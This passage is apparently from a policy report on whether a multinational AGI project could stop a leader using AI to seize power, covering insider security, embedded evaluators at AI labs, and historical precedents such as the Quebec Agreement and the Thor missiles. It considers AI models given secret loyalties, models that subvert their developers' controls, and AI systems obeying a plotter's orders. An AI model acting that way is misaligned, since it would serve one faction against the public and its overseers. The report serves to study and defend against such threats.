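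The agreement determines what the partners' own staff could access. An inspector who can only read logs could leak them but do little else. An engineer who runs a data centre in a partner country might be able to copy the weights for her own or another government, as spies in the Manhattan Project passed on atomic secrets.

### Can security hold against the people in charge?

Davidson and colleagues want security that is "robust against senior executives", both to prevent secret loyalties and to keep people from using models without guardrails. This standard is hard to meet because security departments usually focus on outsiders and junior staff, and they answer to executives, who normally choose the head of security and can ask for exceptions.

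Banks and armed forces have long had ways to limit what one trusted person can do, and an AGI project could adapt them. One is to separate duties, so that the team that trains a model doesn't also approve it or control its training records. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends a risk monitoring team separate from the staff who manage the risks.

Another safeguard is to require several people to approve sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or using a helpful-only model. Two approvers from the same company add little protection if the chief executive can dismiss both, so at least one should be someone whose job the chief executive doesn't control, such as a partner government's official. The rule also has to cover changes to the approval system itself. Otherwise an administrator could remove the requirement for a second approval and then copy the weights alone.

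Software companies often require a second engineer to review a change to their code before it takes effect. If the project did this for its training code, with reviewers from several countries, an insider would find it harder to give a model a hidden loyalty. Logs of who used which model would also help, if the people recorded in them can't edit them. The project could send each new entry to every partner government immediately, so that nobody at one site could erase all the copies.

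All of this slows research down, so the rules would need exceptions for emergencies, which a plotter could exploit. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but they think some would be harder to remove, including government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Even a safeguard that fails can be useful to the partners, because they would know if their official's signature was no longer needed, whereas they might never find a hidden loyalty.

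### What changes when AI replaces the staff?

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. If that work needs 20 engineers, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If AI systems do most of the work and only two engineers know about it, the chance falls to 19%. If the chief executive alone instructs the AI systems, nobody is left to report him. The 10% is invented, and fear may keep all the engineers silent, but a smaller team has fewer people who could report the work.

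A plotter could give the sensitive work to AI systems without dismissing any staff. This would be particularly bad for partner governments, whose engineers would otherwise learn a lot from working beside American researchers and hearing them complain about strange requests. After automation, a partner could have fifty engineers in the building and none who can see the sensitive work.

AI companies haven't reached this point, but The Indian Express reported that METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Partners would therefore do best to negotiate minimum human teams before the project automates those jobs. The teams would need members from several countries and the authority to stop work. They would also need good tools, since ten people overseeing 10,000 AI workers would have a thousand each and would have to rely on some AI systems to report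 on the rest.

Witnesses also need a safe way to raise concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they can stay anonymous. She also suggests legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

In her design for a purely American project, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board and to nominated officials in the executive branch, among others. If the president were the plotter, the warning about him might go to his own officials. Her model for urgent alerts is CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account she cites, any government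 official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. A multinational project would need a version that sent alerts to every member capital at once, without passing them through an American agency.

### Does each extra member make the project safer?

MacAskill and Hadshar's calculation gives a risk of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, when a plotter needs all four governments. But suppose instead that any one of the four could corrupt the system alone. The chance that at least one leader has autocratic aims is

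1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

The second calculation is only an illustration added by this report. It uses their 20% assumption and treats the leaders as independent. The same method gives the chance of finding enough willing leaders under any other rule.

| Governments a plotter needs | Chance with four members | Chance with nine members |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 59% | 87% |
| Any two | 18% | 56% |
| Any three | 2.7% | 26% |
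| Any four | 0.16% | 8.6% |
| Any six | Not possible | 0.3% |

These percentages overstate the chance of an actual seizure, because most leaders with autocratic aims would never try to corrupt a shared project, and many who tried would fail. Copying the weights also wouldn't give a Dutch prime minister control of the American army. Still, the table shows why a project that adds members has to raise the number of governments needed to unlock the system. If any two can unlock it, going from four members to nine roughly triples the chance that at least two would be willing to misuse it.

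A single project can fall under several rows at once. MacAskill's design would require six of the nine founders to decrypt stored weights, and the figure for that row is 0.3%. But any country that hosts the running model might be able to copy the weights. If all nine hosted it, the figure would be 87%, unless the hardware prevented copying.

The partners want any one member to be able to raise a warning. If four partner teams each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an attempt to get round them, the chance that at least one noticed would be about 76%. The chance would be lower if they all read the same logs. Partners should therefore give every member inspection rights, but require many members to agree before anyone copies a model, alters it or removes its safeguards.

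### What have AI companies allowed outsiders to do?

The nearest existing practice is for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. The same argument applies to a coup plotter who never intends to release his best model.

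Within a week of those promises, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, let them talk privately with staff and report to the board unfiltered, and protect them from retaliation. They also said evaluators' funding shouldn't depend on their findings. Partner governments could copy most of these conditions into a treaty.

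Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The six-person team has company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

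OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for models that try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests, starting in early December.

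| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can talk to and can withhold some information | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
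| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes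 the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and that negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. In a project where the danger might come from management, staff would be much less likely to confide in a foreign inspector if a company observer were in the room.

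Some AI company employees may already be afraid to speak up. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The other, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but they can easily lose a source of information if the company can fire their contact.

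### What access would the partners' own staff need?

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the better model for resident engineers, but partner governments would need more access than METR has. Excluding customer data is reasonable when the customers are private people and businesses. An AGI project's customers might include a president's office, though, and the exclusion would then hide what the president's staff had asked the models to do. Excluding model architecture would also make it harder for the engineers to do their job of reviewing the training code.

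According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank. METR can publish its findings and complain about redactions, but it has no such authority behind it. Partner governments would be somewhere in between. The United States could block penalties under the treaty, but the partners could still withhold a signature or a chip licence.

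Partner governments would also need to see evidence that the public can't. Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence out of METR's November report. A resident engineer should be able to send everything to her own government immediately, even if publication has to wait. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a software flaw, but it would give someone plotting a coup advance warning.

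The partners would need access to every model that the project's leaders can use, including unfinished ones and versions without safeguards. But if each government took copies home, any of them could misuse or lose the models. It is safer for the partners' resident staff to test the models on the project's premises, using machines that let staff question and retrain a temporary copy but not remove it. Staff should be able to start a test without asking the director, and no one should be able to substitute a weaker model.

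Testing takes people and computing power as well as permission. The outside team that investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had three researchers and six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If each of the eight partner founders sent six people, as many as METR had at Anthropic, the project would have 48 foreign residents. They would still need AI to help them read most of the records, and using the model they were investigating would be risky.

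If auditors depend on the project for access or computing power, a plotter could stop a troublesome audit by letting that support run out. AI companies do support outside auditors. OpenAI, for example, will pay for the computing power in Transluce's pilot. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives access and usage credits from them. Partner governments would need either enough machines of their own or a fixed share of the project's computing power that the director couldn't reduce. That share could be small, since even one percent could run thousands of AI auditors.

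## What do past coups and past cases of shared control show?

Nobody has tested whether foreign partners could stop an AI-enabled coup, but some past cases are partly comparable. Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could overthrow them, and political scientists have studied how well this works. Governments have also shared atomic research, missiles and satellites with weaker allies, some of whom had a formal right to refuse.

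### Do rival armed forces stop coups?

Many rulers protect themselves from their own army by creating a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studies this practice, called counterbalancing, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that such a force reports to the regime separately from the military chain of command and has access to the places that coup plotters try to capture.

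De Bruin recorded the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (*6+1 Questions*, De Bruin, 2021). Many earlier studies had looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in office, which makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing kept them there. She also included cases where counterbalancing failed. She lists 409 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 207 succeeded, according to a comparison of datasets in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021).

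*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces, but these rulers don't face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services account for this increase, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect.

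De Bruin traced sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to find out why counterbalancing works. Members of a counterbalancing force may resist a coup because they expect the new rulers to disband them. She found that this mattered much more than the difficulty of organising a plot across separate forces whose commanders rarely meet. In Kenya in 1982, for example, air force rebels seized the national radio station, but army and paramilitary police units loyal to President Moi retook it within hours.

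This supports part of the case for a multinational project, because foreign leaders would also lose power to a successful plotter and so would have a similar reason to resist. But the Kenyan units had guns and were near the radio station, whereas a partner government with only a vote would have no means of resisting. Its closest equivalent to a loyal police battalion would be a data centre on its own territory, or a chip licence that it could refuse to renew.

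De Bruin's results are less encouraging about deterrence. Davidson and colleagues hope that some leaders will never try to seize power if they see no clear opportunity. If counterbalancing discouraged plotters in this way, rulers who used it should have faced fewer attempts, but De Bruin did not find that they did. In the earlier bypass formula, counterweights seem to have reduced a plotter's chance of getting past the people in his way without making him less likely to try.

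De Bruin's data can't settle which of two explanations is right. A new force may anger the regular army, which loses money and status to it. Or rulers may create counterweights because they already expect a coup. In that case the attempts would have happened anyway, and counterbalancing may have deterred others that nobody can count. Plotters also choose when to act, and Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk. On that account, a success rate near one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the regime.

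Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, finds it effective. Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, praises De Bruin's book but writes that his own work has left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

Resisting a coup can also lead to war. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil war when the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup in 1963 with the attempt in 1965, which became a civil war. If partner governments had real means to resist an American president, a coup in Washington could likewise become an international conflict. Knowing this, they might hesitate to use those means.

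A more serious difficulty is that De Bruin studied traditional military coups, not executive coups, and did so in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. A presidential guard doesn't protect against a coup by the president it answers to, and might help him carry it out. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found in data on 387 coup attempts that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, which a president seizing power doesn't have to do.

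De Bruin's evidence is therefore more relevant to a general or a company head who wants to overthrow the government than to a head of state. Foreign partners are useful against a president because they don't take his orders, whereas the forces in her data mostly took orders from the ruler.

### How expectations decide coups

Partner governments might also help by changing what people inside the country expect to happen. *Seizing Power* tests Singh's theory that expectations decide whether coups succeed, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. Singh also conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants, and his case studies cover seven attempts in Ghana and the 1991 attempt in the Soviet Union.

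Singh calls a coup a coordination game because, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, each person wants to do what the others are doing. A small example with invented numbers shows how little an officer's own opinion may count. Suppose he values ending up on the winning side at 10 points and on the losing side at zero, and gets 2 extra points for resisting because he dislikes the plotters. If he thinks the coup has a probability q of winning, he joins when

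10q > 10 × (1 − q) + 2,

which means when q is above 60%. Without his dislike of the plotters, the threshold would be 50%.

A foreign government could raise this threshold by credibly promising him shelter. If that made resisting and losing worth 4 points rather than zero, he would join only if q were above 75%. Sheltering engineers or officers who refuse to help would be cheap, and partner governments could promise it in advance.

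In the Soviet case, the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises Singh's account of how they lost. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and cancelled their attack on the parliament.

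Senior plotters are better at making a coup look inevitable, because they have connections throughout the army and more control over what other officers hear. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by officers from the political elite were much more likely to succeed than coups by other officers. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 attempts in their dataset. The people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, such as heads of state and heads of AI projects, would all be insiders, so the overall success rate of about one half may understate their chances.

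Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are from one country, and his data start in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt and occupied much of central Tokyo. Some of the army's leaders sympathised, and undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards the rebels. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down. The officers considered him divine, so nobody with influence could support the rebels after that. A Canadian prime minister would have no such authority over American officers, so her announcement would have to persuade them that others were going to resist.

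Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the hardest case for Singh's theory. The plotters took over television stations and broadcast that they had won, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites this as evidence that controlling the broadcasters isn't enough. According to WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh himself called it a textbook failure because a coup has to appear inevitable. Both views fit the facts, since plotters who control only one medium among many can no longer make a coup look inevitable.

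Partner governments could announce early, through channels a plotter doesn't control, that someone was misusing the project's AI and that they had refused to renew its chip licences. Some people might then decide not to help the plotter. The announcement would not dissuade AI systems that simply followed the plotter's orders.

### What foreign troops did at Incirlik

The 2016 coup also tests whether the presence of foreigners hinders plotters, because some of the plotters operated from Incirlik, a Turkish air base in the south of the country that US forces shared. Most of the 2,500 US military personnel in Turkey worked there, mainly to fight Islamic State in Syria and Iraq.

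Turkish officials said that tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the F-16s that the plotters flew on the night of the coup attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016). The pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that three tankers took off on the orders of the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. These accusations come from the government and its supporters, who defeated the coup. If they are true, the thousands of American troops on the base did not stop the plotters from using it.

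The Americans had no authority over Turkish tankers, and a tanker taking off at night is normal at an air base. A US spokesman quoted by Fighter Sweep said that all American assets in Turkey were fully under control and that nobody had tried to challenge this. Fighter Sweep also lists Incirlik as one of six NATO sites in Europe that house tactical nuclear weapons. The Americans protected their own equipment while their hosts allegedly used other equipment for a coup. Partner staff in an American data centre could end up in the same position if they guarded their own machines but couldn't see what the others were doing.

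When the coup began to fail, Van asked the Americans for asylum. According to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), they refused, reportedly telling him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. Turkish police arrested him there. Early reports put total arrests at the base at ten to twelve.

The Turkish government then showed how much power a host has over a foreign partner. It closed its airspace to military aircraft and cut off the base's electricity. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American operations stopped for about a day and the power stayed off for about six. The Americans ran the base on generators and sent aircraft from elsewhere. Partner governments with staff in an American data centre would need backup power and independent communications to keep monitoring it during a similar cutoff, and the US government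 could still order those staff to leave.

The American presence also made the United States a suspect. Turkey's labour minister said he believed Washington was behind the coup, a claim that US secretary of state John Kerry rejected. A president attempting a coup could similarly accuse partner staff of spying and use the accusation to justify expelling them.

The Incirlik case is weak evidence because nobody had asked the Americans there to watch for a coup. Other cases suggest foreign troops make a difference when their government orders them to fight. In Gabon in 1964, French paratroopers put the overthrown president back in office within about two days. When officers overthrew Niger's elected president in 2023, France and the United States both had large numbers of troops in the country, but neither used them to restore him. Partner governments in an AGI project would be very unlikely to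 send troops against the United States, so they couldn't do what France did in Gabon.

### Britain's right to refuse the atomic bomb

Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing authority over AI. The agreement is a good test of a formal veto because it gave Britain, the junior partner, a say over the most powerful technology of its time, the atomic bomb.

Britain started serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States, but by early 1943 the much larger American programme had stopped sharing most of its information. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume sharing, and on 19 August 1943 they signed an agreement that merged the British project with the Manhattan Project. According to doc.surf's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries agreed never to use the weapons against each other, and not to use them against anyone else or pass information to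 other countries unless both consented. The United States also got a veto over Britain's commercial and industrial uses of nuclear energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint project.

On paper, Britain therefore had a veto over the atomic bombing of Japan. American officials followed the clause and asked for Britain's consent. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved this without a long debate in his government, and he later described the agreement among the Allied leaders as automatic.

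No one knows what would have happened if he had refused. The bombs, the aircraft and the crews were all American, so Britain had no physical way to prevent the attack. By the time Britain consented, most of the work was finished and its scientists had already contributed what they knew.

The partnership ended soon after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which barred the United States from sharing information about atomic weapons with other countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt had made it in secret. In 1944 he had also promised Churchill full collaboration after the war. After Roosevelt's death, American officials couldn't find their copy of that promise, which was filed among a naval aide's papers.

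In 1947, leading senators were appalled to learn that Britain could veto American use of the bomb, and they wanted the clause removed. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948, less than four and a half years after the Quebec Agreement. The United States also got a larger share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Britain got limited technical information in return. Britain still had something to trade because the two countries controlled that uranium jointly.

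The loss of the veto mattered within three years. In November 1950, President Truman said that his government was considering using the bomb in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington and tried to regain a right of consent. The public statement after their meeting said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed.

Congress ended Britain's rights through ordinary legislation that seemed patriotic to its members, under a president who did not want a coup. A published treaty that Congress had approved would be harder to discard than Roosevelt's secret promise, but a later Congress could still override it in American law. Partner governments in an AGI project should therefore plan for the possibility that a democratic American government will end their rights, which might leave fewer people able to stop a later president from attempting a coup.

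The uranium may be a better precedent than the veto. Countries that make essential equipment for advanced chips would have similar leverage as long as the project needed new supplies. Britain's dependence on American economic aid also weakened its bargaining position, and many partners in an AGI project would depend on American military protection.

### What Klaus Fuchs cost the partnership

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, is the standard example of the danger of letting a partner's staff into a secret project. He went to the United States with the British scientific mission in late 1943 and later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Americans had relied on British assurances about his background. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

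Keeping the British out wouldn't have kept the secret, though, because two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed information to the Soviet Union. So every member of an AGI project should be able to check the staff other members send, and the host's own employees need the same checks.

Fuchs's arrest for spying in February 1950 also hurt Britain by helping to end its talks with the United States about renewing closer atomic cooperation. Partner governments in a multinational AGI project could likewise lose their access because of one spy, even if their other staff had done nothing wrong.

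A similar spy could do more damage in an AGI project, because someone who stole model weights would already have the finished product. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it received Fuchs's information, and it didn't test a bomb until August 1949.

### Two keys for one missile

Britain later had a veto that didn't depend on American goodwill. Between 1959 and 1963 it hosted 60 Thor nuclear missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union. Britain owned the missiles and the Royal Air Force operated them, but the United States kept custody of the warheads. The two governments had agreed that any launch would need a joint decision.

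The United States and Britain shared control of the nuclear missiles through two keys. A British officer used one to launch the missile and an American officer used the other to arm its warhead, so neither could carry out a nuclear attack alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Royal Air Force brought most of the missiles to a high state of readiness, but neither government ordered a launch. The two governments retired the missiles in 1963 because newer weapons were faster to fire and easier to protect. Neither government ever had to withhold its key to stop the other.

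This is the most encouraging case for a partner government. The missile would not launch unless a British officer helped, so Britain didn't need to detect anything, win a vote or act quickly to stop a launch. Britain could also defend its half of the system, since the launch sites were on British soil and British crews ran them.

Most of the AGI project's American data centres would lack these advantages. The partners' keys would have to work in buildings surrounded by American police and soldiers. The partners would be more like the American officers with the Thor missiles, who were few in number and stationed in Britain. The United States could rely on those officers partly because it was much stronger than Britain, and taking their keys by force would have been an extraordinary step. A small partner could not count on the same protection for its keyholders.

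The keys also covered only 60 missiles, so the United States could still have used its other nuclear weapons without British consent. The two governments had agreed that using American bomber bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision, but Britain had no key to enforce this. Margaret Thatcher's government accepted the same kind of promise when American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, and critics complained that there was no second key. An AGI project could repeat this pattern if it had strong technical controls on the shared models but only promises about the lead government's military AI.

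### How Intelsat's partners gained votes

The partners in Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded by eleven countries in 1964, gained power over time. At first, the United States held about 61% of the votes through Comsat, an American company that also managed the system. Western European members had about 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest.

For the most important decisions, the United States needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote. The other members had 39 points, so blocking a decision required more than 26.5. The Western Europeans had enough votes between them to do this, but no single European country did.

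Intelsat's original arrangement was interim, and its members negotiated a permanent one from 1969 to 1971. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40% of the votes, however much it invested. Comsat, the American member, also had to hand over management to an international staff by the end of the 1970s. The American share later fell to around a quarter as other countries used the system more. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

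The partners achieved this because the United States still needed them. An international telephone call requires a station at each end, so a satellite network without foreign members would have earned very little. Forethought concludes that Intelsat proves several governments can together build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat is also evidence that a leading country will give up a majority of the votes when its partners have something it can't replace.

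An AGI project might not need its partners for that long. The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" could still be in force when AGI arrives, so the members might not renegotiate it until the United States already had AGI. By then, foreign customers would still be valuable, but foreign engineers and perhaps foreign suppliers would matter less. Partners would do better to negotiate an original agreement that reduces the American vote share over time.

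Even within Intelsat, the United States had leverage that its partners couldn't vote away. In the early 1970s, France and Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellites, called Symphonie, on American rockets. The United States agreed only on the condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This encouraged European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Partners in an AGI project might likewise want their own chips and some ability to train models, although MacAskill's proposed ban on frontier training outside the project would limit what they could train.

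### How far the comparison reaches

| Case | What the partner could block | Whether it did | How the arrangement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incirlik, 2016 (the partner is the United States) | Use of American equipment, but nothing on the Turkish side | No | US operations resumed after the coup failed |
| Quebec Agreement | Use of the atomic bomb, on paper | No, Britain consented in 1945 | Congress ended most cooperation in 1946, and Britain gave up its consent right in 1948 |
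| Thor missiles | Any nuclear launch from the 60 missiles in Britain | Neither government ever sought a launch | Both governments retired the missiles in 1963 |
| Intelsat | Major decisions, if enough members voted together | They won new voting rules through negotiation | It became a private company in 2001 |

No partner in these cases had to stop a head of government from using a shared technology against his own citizens. Britain's vetoes were about war with another country, and Intelsat's votes were mostly about money and engineering. These cases can't show whether Japan or Canada would risk its alliance with the United States to protect American courts and elections.

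The technology was also easier to control than AI. A government that withheld its key to a Thor missile didn't have to worry that someone had copied the missile, as it would with an AI model's weights.

Research on coups doesn't fill this gap, because every plotter in De Bruin's and Singh's data needed human soldiers to obey or at least stand aside. Experiments on AI are needed to learn whether military AI systems would refuse an illegal order, as some soldiers do.

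## Is a multinational project safer than the realistic alternatives?

Whether a multinational project would make a coup less likely depends on what would happen without one. Foreign partners look valuable compared with an American project that answers only to the president. They look less valuable compared with several competing companies regulated by the government, because MacAskill's design would stop those companies from training their own frontier models.

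In his design for Forethought, MacAskill compares a multinational project with three alternatives, and he considers much more than coups.

| Alternative | What a multinational project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Limit the power of any one country, have more legitimacy, share benefits by formal agreement, and gain a larger lead over competitors | Move slowly or make bad decisions because of bureaucracy, and have more people to guard against spying |
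| Private companies under regulation | Create a monopoly that leaves more time to manage risks, and improve security through government involvement | Concentrate power and reduce innovation |
| UN-led global project | Get started at all, make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and avoid stalemate in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy, and leave out China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

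A multinational project would spread power more widely than a US-only project, which counts in its favor, but less widely than a group of independent companies, which counts against it.

### If the alternative is a US-only project

A single national project is the easiest alternative to compare on coup risk. Both options put frontier AI in one project, but only the multinational one has partners who might constrain a president. If the partners' powers turned out to be worthless, a president would be about as free to attempt a coup as under a national project.

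A president might gain more by seizing a multinational project, though. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, and to get the best chips first. A president who took it over would then have a longer lead over everyone who might resist him. For the project to be safer, the partners have to make a seizure unlikely enough to outweigh the danger of that longer lead.

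National projects can also be extremely secretive. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Truman didn't know until after Roosevelt's death. Eight foreign governments would at least know about a multinational AGI project. But partners can keep secrets too, and most of Congress didn't know about the bomb even though the British government did.

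### The case for keeping several projects

Hadshar and Davidson's objection to centralisation is the most serious one for supporters of a multinational project. In their December 2024 note for Forethought, they expect that merging all Western AGI development would concentrate power in three ways.

Rival projects would disappear, and their staff have both the expertise to spot wrongdoing at another developer and a commercial reason to expose it. Everyone outside the project would probably have worse AI, because a monopoly doesn't have to sell good products soon and cheaply, as competing companies do. The project would also become more entangled with the US government, because the president can involve himself more deeply in one project than in five.

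All of this would help a plotter, who could more easily keep the best AI to himself and make it secretly loyal to him, and who would face fewer independent centres of power. Davidson and colleagues' warnings about shared military software and auditors who lack comparable AI also apply here.

A well-designed project could limit some of these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project's charter could also bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies. But the project would follow these rules only as a matter of policy. A monopoly that stops selling its best model loses much less than a company whose customers can switch to rivals. Hadshar and Davidson therefore ask what would make a central project keep to its checks once it became hugely powerful.

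Partner governments could help prevent an AI-enabled coup, but their protection is incomplete as long as their keys and off-switches don't work reliably in the United States. Rival companies already exist and don't need new hardware to restrain each other.

Competition could also fail if one company automated its research and pulled so far ahead that its rivals could no longer check its models or offer customers something as good. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and possibly also sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. They think such measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. But their question applies here too, since a sufficiently powerful company might ignore these rules. The main difference from a multinational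 project is that a company has a government above it that could enforce them.

The concern about entanglement with the US government, raised mostly about an American-run project, is weaker for a multinational one because foreign officials would share some decisions. Losing rival projects is equally serious in both cases. Inspectors from a partner country such as the Netherlands can have a rival's motive to expose wrongdoing, but they would not have their own AI to match the project's.

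Hadshar and Davidson say they could be wrong if only a central project can keep its weights safe from China, or if governments turn out to be bad at regulating several companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much larger might accept a higher risk of a coup in exchange for a slower, more controlled path to AGI.

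### How much would rivals help?

Having several companies adds watchers, but it also adds chief executives who might try to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company head has a 5% chance of attempting a coup, and that each rival independently has a probability d of noticing and stopping him. With three companies, the risk is approximately

3 × 5% × (1 − d)².

If d is 50%, the risk is about 3.8%, lower than the 5% risk from one company with nobody watching. If d is 30%, the risk is about 7.4%. Three companies are safer than one only if d is above roughly 42%.

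That is a demanding standard for rivals, who can test each other's products and hire each other's staff but can't see unreleased models or training data. A fair comparison would also include a single project with foreign inspectors. If those inspectors stopped half of all attempts, the risk from one project would fall to 2.5%, and three companies would need a d of about 59% to match it.

Rival companies help in a different way if the plotter is the president. He can approach every company and needs only one to agree. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of helping him, the chance that at least one would help is about 66%. But his opponents could still use AI from any company that refused, so he wouldn't be the only person with powerful AI. After centralisation, nobody outside the project could provide his opponents with powerful AI.

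### What a monopoly could buy

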